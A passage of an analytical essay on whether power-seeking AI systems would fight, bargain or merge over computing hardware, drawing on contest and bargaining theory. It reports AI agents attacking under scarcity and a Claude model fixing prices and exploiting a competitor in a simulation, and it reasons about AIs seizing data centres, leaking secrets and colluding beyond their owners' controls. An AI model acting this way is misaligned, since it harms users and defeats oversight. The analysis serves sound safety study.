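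At present, people mostly decide which models spread. Developers make more copies of a model when customers will pay for it, so selection favours models that customers find useful. A popular model could end up on most of the world's chips without doing anything to get there, so a large share of the hardware doesn't show that a model seeks it.

### Whether leaders have locked out their rivals

Hardware alone does not seem to keep a leader ahead for good, since the best AI models have not kept coming from the same place. Epoch AI counts 17 changes of lead on its capabilities index between February 2024 and June 2026. GPT-4 had led for 352 days before that, but no later model had led for more than 98 days, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

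Counting models exaggerates the turnover among companies, because a company can overtake its own model, as OpenAI did when o1 took the lead from o1-mini. On Epoch AI's scores, OpenAI's models led for all but about three weeks between August 2025 and June 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro went ahead on 18 November, and GPT-5.2 Pro overtook it on 11 December. Epoch AI also counts any rise in the estimated score as a change of lead, even though some of the differences fall within the margin of error.

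For most of that time, the company with the most hardware did not have the best model. At the end of 2025, Google owned roughly three times as much AI compute as OpenAI used, but much of it served cloud customers and Google's other products. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind had 1.58 million H100-equivalents, slightly fewer than OpenAI, though the estimates are too uncertain to tell which lab had more.

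More training compute does not always produce a higher-scoring model. In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4, the product of the largest known training run. A month later, OpenAI released GPT-5, which scored three points higher with about an eighth of the training compute. The compute estimates for both models are speculative, but they would have to be badly wrong for GPT-5 to have used more than Grok 4.

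Developers with much less hardware have stayed fairly close behind. Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, up from three months between 2023 and October 2025. Under a stricter test, which required the open model's estimated score to exceed the closed model's, the 2026 gap was six months. The true gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and leading companies don't always release their best models.

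Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14, according to Epoch AI, and none has taken the lead in that time. China's developers have had far less hardware, so their lag is some evidence that a large disadvantage in compute can keep a rival out of first place, though it hasn't kept them from following. DeepSeek's V4 Pro nearly matched GPT-5's score eight and a half months after GPT-5 came out, with about a seventh of the estimated training compute.

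The record is good evidence against lock-out under recent conditions but weaker evidence about b, because a steady lag in months is compatible with a growing lead in hardware. In the reinvestment example, the trailing system passes the leader's starting point of 2 units during the second period for each value of b. It stays less than two periods behind from then on, yet after five periods the leader has 1.4 times as much compute under one value of b and 8.7 times as much under another. Likewise, a leader four months ahead has 1.3 times as much compute if compute doubles every year and 16 times as much if it doubles every month.

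Rivals may also have kept up partly because knowledge spreads between companies, and that could change. In a forum discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, a commenter argues that leaks and spying would fall sharply once AIs did all the sensitive research, because no human would know the secrets. On this view, even a small nation could outgrow everyone else with a long enough head start (perhaps months, certainly years), provided other countries didn't attack it or impose a very strong trade embargo.

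The embargo is a serious obstacle, since a small nation would have to import nearly all its chips. The commenter also expects that the leader could easily stop its AIs from leaking secrets, which would be true of AIs that reliably did what their owner wanted. But an AI with its own goals might have good reason to pass secrets to a rival in exchange for the use of the rival's hardware.

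## Whether rival systems would fight, trade or share

If one AI has secrets and another has spare hardware, both can gain by trading. They could also fight over the hardware, but fighting would use up some of it.

### What a fight costs

In 1980 the economist Gordon Tullock described a contest in which effort improves a player's chance of winning but never makes it certain. In the simplest version, a player's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. If two rivals spend x and y to win a prize worth V, the first can expect a net gain of

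V × x / (x + y) − x

It should spend more as long as each extra unit adds more than one unit to its expected winnings, so it stops where

V × y / (x + y)² = 1

Equal rivals each spend a quarter of the prize (x = V/4), as *Strategically equivalent contests* notes. Two AIs fighting over 100 units of compute would each spend the equivalent of 25 units on attack and defence, for an even chance of getting all 100. On average, each would come out 25 units ahead, compared with 50 if they had split the hardware evenly instead.

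| Equal rivals | Each spends | All of them spend | Average net gain for each | Share for each if they split it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 3 | 22 | 67 | 11 | 33 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 | 10 |

A fight wastes less when the hardware is worth much more to one rival than to the other. If it is worth ten times as much to one AI, that AI spends ten times as much on the fight as its rival and wins 91% of the time. Together the two spend only about 9% of what the hardware is worth to the likely winner, so an AI with much more at stake has less reason to avoid a fight.

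These results assume that only the ratio of the two efforts matters. A player who spends one unit against a rival who spends nothing is then certain to win, so there is a strong incentive to attack undefended hardware. The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that the results change significantly if success depends on the difference between the efforts. One unit of effort might then raise an AI's chance of winning a prize worth 100 units from 50% to only 50.5%. The AI would spend 1 unit for an expected gain of 0.5, so neither side would fight. Strongly defended hardware may be closer to this second case, because a small attack on it achieves almost nothing.

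### Why a deal should beat a fight

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states go to war when both sides lose something by fighting. Both would have been better off agreeing beforehand to whatever division of territory the war produced, because they would have kept what it destroyed.

The same reasoning applies to hardware. Suppose two AIs dispute 100 units of compute. The stronger has a 70% chance of winning a fight for all of it, and a fight costs each side the equivalent of 10 units. Fighting is worth 70 − 10 = 60 to the stronger AI and 30 − 10 = 20 to the weaker. Any split that gives the stronger between 60 and 80 units therefore suits both. In general, if p is the stronger side's chance of winning and a and b are the two sides' costs as shares of the prize, both prefer a deal that gives the stronger side a share x when

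p − a < x < p + b

This is the bargaining range, and it widens as the losses from fighting grow. If each AI lost only 2 units by fighting, the range would shrink from 60–80 to 68–72.

Fearon adds that the range is wider still when the parties dislike gambling. This matters a great deal for AIs with diminishing returns to compute. The prover, the proof-seeking AI from earlier sections, gets half its best possible outcome from just 0.7 units. It would rather have 0.7 units for certain than toss a coin for 25, even if the toss used up no resources. The predictor, which wants to predict text ever more accurately, would accept about 90 units for certain over a coin toss between 30,000 units and an outcome worth nothing to it. An AI that valued every unit equally would need 15,000 units to give up the same toss.

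AIs that get diminishing returns from extra compute should be easy to satisfy with a deal, even though an AI that makes predictions would keep buying compute long after one that proves theorems had stopped. The hardest rivals to satisfy would be AIs that need nearly all the hardware to achieve anything, because half of it is worth almost nothing to them.

### Hidden strength and indivisible stakes

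Rivals can fail to reach a deal that would benefit both if they disagree about who would win a fight. In the example above, suppose the weaker AI believes its chance of winning is 60% instead of 30%. It will then demand at least 50 units while the stronger demands at least 60, so no split of the 100 units can satisfy both.

They could try to settle the disagreement by comparing what they know. But each gains from appearing stronger than it is, so neither has much reason to believe the other. An AI may also be unable to prove its strength without losing it. If its best weapon is a flaw that its rival hasn't found in its own software, showing the flaw lets the rival fix it.

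Even a rival that knows the odds of winning can misjudge how much the other side wants to avoid a fight. Suppose the stronger AI thinks there is a 70% chance that a fight would do the weaker one damage worth 25 units and a 30% chance that the damage would be worth only 10. The weaker AI would accept a demand for 80 units in either case. A demand for 95 would succeed 70% of the time and otherwise lead to a fight worth 60 to the stronger AI, for an average of 84.5. The stronger AI therefore demands 95 and accepts a 30% risk of a fight. The weaker AI can say that a fight would do it little damage, but it would say so whether or not that was true. Fearon proves, for a simple model of this kind, that such talk changes neither the demand nor the risk.

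Two rival AIs can usually divide compute, either by taking half the chips each or by using all of them on alternate days. Being the first AI to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else is harder to split, but rivals could still toss a coin for it, much as Mafia bosses have reportedly used lotteries to share out construction contracts.

A coin toss may not prevent a fight, because the loser can gain by rejecting the result. Suppose two AIs want a prize worth 100 that they can't divide. Each has an even chance of winning a fight, and each loses 10 by fighting, whoever wins. On average, a coin toss is worth 50 to each and a fight is worth 40, so both prefer the toss. But the loser of the toss has nothing, and a fight is still worth 40 to it, so it will fight unless something forces it to accept the result. For this kind of reason, Powell (2006) argues that indivisible stakes should count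 as a problem of keeping promises.

### Why promises about compute are hard to keep

Fearon uses two gunslingers to illustrate the problem of broken promises. Each would rather live in peace than face a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to keep the peace. Repeated dealings don't help, because a gunslinger who has been killed can't retaliate.

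Two AIs are in a similar position if attacking first gives a large advantage. Suppose two equally strong AIs could fight over 100 units, each would lose 10 units by fighting, and whichever attacked first would have a 65% chance of winning all 100. Attacking first would then gain either AI 55 units on average, and no split can give both of them 55. If attacking first raised the chance of winning only to 55%, neither would gain on average by attacking a rival that accepted a split giving each between 45 and 55. Cyberattacks may often favour the first mover, since the victim can fix the vulnerabilities once it knows about them. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages have caused wars by themselves, even in 1914, but he thinks they make other disputes harder to settle.

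A change in strength can also ruin a deal. Suppose two AIs must divide 100 units a year for three years, and the winner of a fight keeps everything from then on. They are evenly matched this year, but next year one will have better software and an 80% chance of winning. A fight still costs each side 10 units. The trailing AI can fight now, which is worth

0.5 × 300 − 10 = 140

If the trailing AI waits, fighting next year will be worth only 0.2 × 200 − 10 = 30 units to it, so the leader will have no reason to leave it more than 30 over the last two years. Even if the leader gives up all 100 units this year, the trailing AI gets only 130 in total. It therefore attacks now, although an even split for three years would have given each side 150. Both AIs know this, and the leader would gladly promise the even split, but next year it would have an incentive to break that promise.

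Compute makes the problem worse because conceding some of it can change who is stronger. Suppose each AI's chance of winning equals its share of the hardware. They start with 50 units each, and one demands 10 more. If the other gives way, it keeps 40, which is no worse for it than fighting. But the first AI now has a 60% chance of winning and can demand another 10, then another, until its rival has nothing. An AI that foresees this may prefer to fight over the first 10 units. Finland refused to give Stalin a few tiny islands in 1939 partly because it expected him to use them to press for more, and the refusal led to a war that both sides wanted to avoid.

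Fearon notes that war is possible in such cases only if the smallest transfer the parties can make causes a sudden jump in one side's chances of winning. If they can hand over the resource in small enough pieces, the stronger side can always ask for so little that the weaker side is better off giving way than fighting. Compute is easier to divide than an island, since cloud companies rent it out by the hour. The exception is hardware that becomes useful only in a large block, such as the last few thousand chips an AI needs to train a better successor. Small transfers can avoid a fight, but the weaker AI may still lose its hardware a little at a time.

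The stronger AI can also make a deal safer by giving up some of its new advantage. In the three-year example, it could share its better software so that the two stayed equal. It would lose some bargaining power but might avoid being attacked. Sharing would be a mistake if the software also let the rival grow faster than the stronger AI, which is a risk whenever small leads in hardware compound.

### Inspecting code and merging goals

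AIs may be able to make promises believable in ways that people can't. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), Moshe Tennenholtz considered programs that can read each other's code before choosing whether to cooperate. One such program cooperates only if its rival's code is identical to its own. If both players use it, they cooperate, and neither can gain by switching to another program, because the other player's program would then refuse to cooperate.

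Cooperation that requires identical code is fragile because one extra space would end it. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues instead described a program that searches for a proof that its rival will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. Two such programs cooperate even if different people wrote them, provided each can search for long enough.

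Today's AI models would be hard for a rival to inspect. A model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers or more, and nobody knows how to prove from them that it will keep a promise. A rival could instead run a copy in simulated situations to see whether it cheats, but the copy might recognise the test. The model's owner would also have to give the rival a working copy, unless both sides trusted a third party to run the test.

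Inspectors also have to establish that the AI they are shown is the one in control. Some chips can produce a signed record of the program they have loaded, which would help inspectors check those chips. But the record can't rule out another copy on a server in another country that could later break the agreement.

Merging goals would go further. The two AIs could build a successor that pursues a weighted sum of their goals, then shut themselves down:

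U = w × (A's goal) + (1 − w) × (B's goal)

This works very well for the prover and the predictor. With equal weights and 30,000 units of compute, the successor would use about 14 units for the proof and the rest for prediction. Each original goal would be met almost as well as if all the hardware were devoted to it, and no separate rival would remain to break the deal.

Merging into a successor that maximizes a weighted sum of both goals works badly for two AIs that value each additional unit of compute as much as the last. If A's goal has a weight of 0.7 and B's has 0.3, each unit adds 0.7 when the successor spends it on A's goal and 0.3 when it spends it on B's, so A's goal gets everything. B would refuse to merge on those terms. The two AIs could instead build a fixed division of hardware into the successor, which is closer to an ordinary deal with a reliable enforcer.

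Both AIs would also need to know how to build a successor with exactly the goals they agreed on. AI developers can't do this reliably today, and an AI that couldn't do it either would be taking a large risk by shutting itself down. Each side would have to make sure the other had not kept a spare copy of itself.

### Trade while it pays

Benson-Tilsen and Soares predict that rational agents will trade and cooperate only as long as this gets them more than force or other means would. Suppose an AI can get 4 units of work a day by trading with the owner of a data centre. If it seized the data centre, it would get 10 units a day but use 7 of them to keep control, leaving 3, so it trades. If better hacking tools let it keep control with only 5 units, seizing the data centre would leave it 5 a day and it would stop trading, although its goal had not changed.

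The online essay *Prediction*, by Karl von Wendt, makes a stronger case for conflict. People benefit from cooperating because they have different skills and can't raise their own mental capacity beyond a certain limit. But an AI with enough computing power could acquire any skill its rival had. Von Wendt concludes that such an AI would gain nothing by leaving a rival in control of even a small fraction of the world's compute. Whichever AI got ahead would outsmart the others and take their hardware, until only one was left.

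This shows at most that an AI would prefer to have its rival's hardware if it could take it without losing anything. If the AI would lose more than it gained by taking the hardware, it does better to leave it alone, even if it has little need for its rival's skills. Von Wendt's conclusion therefore depends on one AI becoming so much stronger that it could win with few losses. The growth of AI companies so far gives only mixed support for the idea that a leader in hardware pulls far ahead.

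A larger AI might also be harder to keep under control. In the discussion of *Prediction*, a commenter suggests that the more hardware an AI runs on, the greater the chance that some part of it will malfunction and revolt. Von Wendt replies that the AI could check everything twice and build spare capacity, which would take more compute. If the commenter is right, an AI that absorbs a rival's hardware may create a new rival within itself.

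Other writers expect cooperation to last. J. Storrs Hall's case that AIs would behave ethically for the sake of trade relies partly on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose one AI can write ten proofs or design ten chips in a day, while a weaker one can write four proofs or design one chip. To design a chip, the first AI gives up one proof and the second gives up four. Both gain if the first designs a chip for the second in exchange for two proofs. This directly counters von Wendt's claim that a more skilled AI has no reason to cooperate, but it shows only that trading is better than leaving each other alone, and the stronger AI could also attack.

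Mark Waser went further in 2008, arguing that cooperation and trade are convergent instrumental goals, so intelligent systems would tend to become ethical. He called ethics "an attractor in the space of intelligent behavior". Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that this holds only while cooperation is the easiest way to get resources from people. They consider this a reasonable assumption unless the machine becomes much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

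Even after their reply, Waser has a good argument about rivals of similar strength. An AI that cheats one partner may lose the others, so a reputation for honesty is useful when there are many potential partners who share information. It is much less useful if the AI can eliminate its victim before anyone else finds out. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model can't show how such rivals would behave, because it includes other agents only by assuming that the AI can already predict what they will do.

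### Language models with limited resources

Researchers have tested small versions of the problem by giving language models something scarce to share. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024), five AI agents fished in a simulated lake that could hold 100 tonnes of fish. The fish left at the end of each month doubled, up to that limit. Starting with a full lake, if each agent caught 10 tonnes, the remaining 50 would grow back to 100. If each caught 15, the remaining 25 would grow back to only 50, which is too little for the agents to repeat their catch.

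Across this and two similar tasks, even the best model sustained the resource in fewer than 54% of runs, although all the agents in a run normally used the same model. The agents did better when they could talk to each other and when they were asked to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. Those models are now well out of date, but the result shows that copies of one AI won't necessarily share well.

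*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) describes an experiment in which agents lived in a simulated world, used up energy and died when it ran out. They could gather more energy, share it, reproduce or attack each other. They often shared energy when it was plentiful, but under extreme scarcity, attack rates rose above 80% in the strongest models. The researchers had not told the agents to put their own survival first, but the models' training data presumably included many stories in which people fight over scarce food.

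In 2026, Andon Labs, a company that tests how well AI agents run businesses, put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in charge of a simulated vending-machine business with three AI competitors. The model persuaded all three to fix their prices, at $2.50 for most items, which avoided a price war at customers' expense. When one competitor ran out of stock, the model took advantage of its need and sold it some at markups of up to 75%.

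The agents in the Hugging Face incident cooperated much more readily, some of them in ways that reduced their own chances of success. They were working on the same kind of exercise and could benefit from the same discovery, so they had less to fight over than the agents in the energy experiment.

None of these agents was competing for computing power for its own use. There was also no owner who could set limits, and a model may behave more ruthlessly when it treats a situation as a game. The simulations are better evidence that scarcity and communication affect behaviour than of how often real AI systems would fight. A closer test would give two agents different tasks on one shared server, let them negotiate over its use, and vary whether either could take the other's share unnoticed.

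### Sabotage between states

States already face something like the three-year problem, since a country that expects a rival to gain an overwhelming lead in AI may want to act while it still can. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument here and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war, mainly because the leading country can't make a believable promise about how it will use its lead.

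In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose managing the danger through deterrence, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They expect that if one state tried to build an AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project. The rivals might start with spying and covert cyberattacks, then move to open sabotage and, if that failed, physical attacks on data centres. A state that expected this would have less reason to race ahead.

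States would have to work to maintain MAIM. Each side would have to know that the other was ready to sabotage it, so that neither mistook a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. The proposal recommends better cyberweapons as an alternative to bombing, data centres far from cities, AI-assisted inspections, and off-switches that several states control jointly. States that could see which projects were dangerous would have less reason to attack everyday AI services.

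In Fearon's terms, joint off-switches and inspections help because they make promises easier to enforce. But easy sabotage lets a side attack with fewer resources, which narrows the range of deals that both sides prefer to a fight.

Critics, including Wildeford in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that the threat of sabotage would work. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists what it would require: clear red lines, a way to monitor them, and a believable ability and willingness to attack. Large training runs might be fairly easy to sabotage, but governments may be too slow to develop the methods. Destroying a data centre would also be a dramatic escalation between the United States and China, and even sabotage has typically happened in wartime.

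AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would find it harder to observe each other's progress than the proposal acknowledges. Even fairly good intelligence could produce many false alarms. Suppose one in 20 large AI projects crosses a red line, and spies classify 90% of projects correctly whether or not they cross it. If a state attacked every project its spies reported as dangerous, about two-thirds of its targets would be harmless.

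*Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that MAIM works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it, and that it would probably be temporary, because better chips and algorithms would let states build dangerous AIs with smaller, less visible projects. States might also want AIs that strongly favoured their own side and policed its rivals, which could encourage the AIs to seek power. The paper acknowledges that an open race also risks escalation.

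Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that no superpower would stand by while a rival gained an insurmountable lead. If they are right, states will threaten sabotage whether or not anyone endorses it, which is a good reason to want inspections and clear communication that make the threats less dangerous. The argument gives less reason to expect deterrence to hold, since states with a strong motive to attack can still misjudge when to do it.

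States have attacked data centres in wartime. Antoniuk (2026), in *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia*, reports that in October Ukrainian drones hit three of the technology company Yandex's six Russian data centres. One of them reportedly housed two of the company's three supercomputers for training AI. Earlier in the year, Iranian drones hit three Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain.

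According to Antena 3's Romanian summary of a Politico article, Ukraine wanted to disrupt military planning and communications, and an official described the strikes as showing Russia that Ukraine could respond in kind. The attackers were not trying to stop a superintelligence. Russia had repeatedly attacked Ukraine's digital infrastructure, so having vulnerable data centres on both sides had protected neither country. But they were already at war, and MAIM's supporters hope to deter rivals who are at peace.

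The strikes also disrupted email, payments, navigation and food deliveries for people who had no part in the fighting. TechTarget's *Middle East AWS attack highlights data center vulnerabilities* reports that nearly 60 Amazon cloud services went down after the attacks in the Gulf. Six months later, according to Mint's *Decoded*, Amazon said it could not restore data that customers had kept only at two of the damaged sites. Most customers recovered from backups or copies elsewhere.

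### People who use the same machines

Rival AIs could do similar damage to other users without drones. An AI attacking another on a shared cloud might flood the network, shut down servers or corrupt storage that a hospital also uses. In Tullock's contest, two AIs fighting over 100 units of compute spend the equivalent of 50 between them. If they spend it as computing time, half the capacity goes on attack and defence and benefits no one else.

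Trade would keep the chips working but could raise the price of renting them. A hospital with $1 million a year can rent about 57 chips around the clock at $2 an hour. If two wealthy AIs bid the price up to $4, the hospital can rent only 28. Chip owners would gain from the higher price, and companies would have more reason to build new data centres, but the hospital might wait years for those.

An agreement to share would protect the AIs that made it but might leave everyone else out. Two AIs that each control 40% of a cloud could settle their dispute by splitting the 20% that people still use. The simulated vending businesses did something similar when they agreed on the prices they charged customers. People would be safer if they had something to offer the AIs or could make a seizure less worthwhile, for instance by switching off the power.

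If the AIs merged, people would lose the benefit of having rivals watch each other. An AI that wants its competitor's hardware has a good reason to report that competitor for stealing compute, but a merged AI has no such competitor. People would then depend on whether either original AI cared about them and how much weight the merged AI gave to that concern.

On today's clouds, the owner can enforce agreements between AIs, which no one can do for the gunslingers in Fearon's example. The owner can give each AI a fixed quota, keep some machines for people and cut off any program that exceeds its share. Two AIs then don't need to trust each other to keep an agreement, as long as neither can get around the owner's controls.
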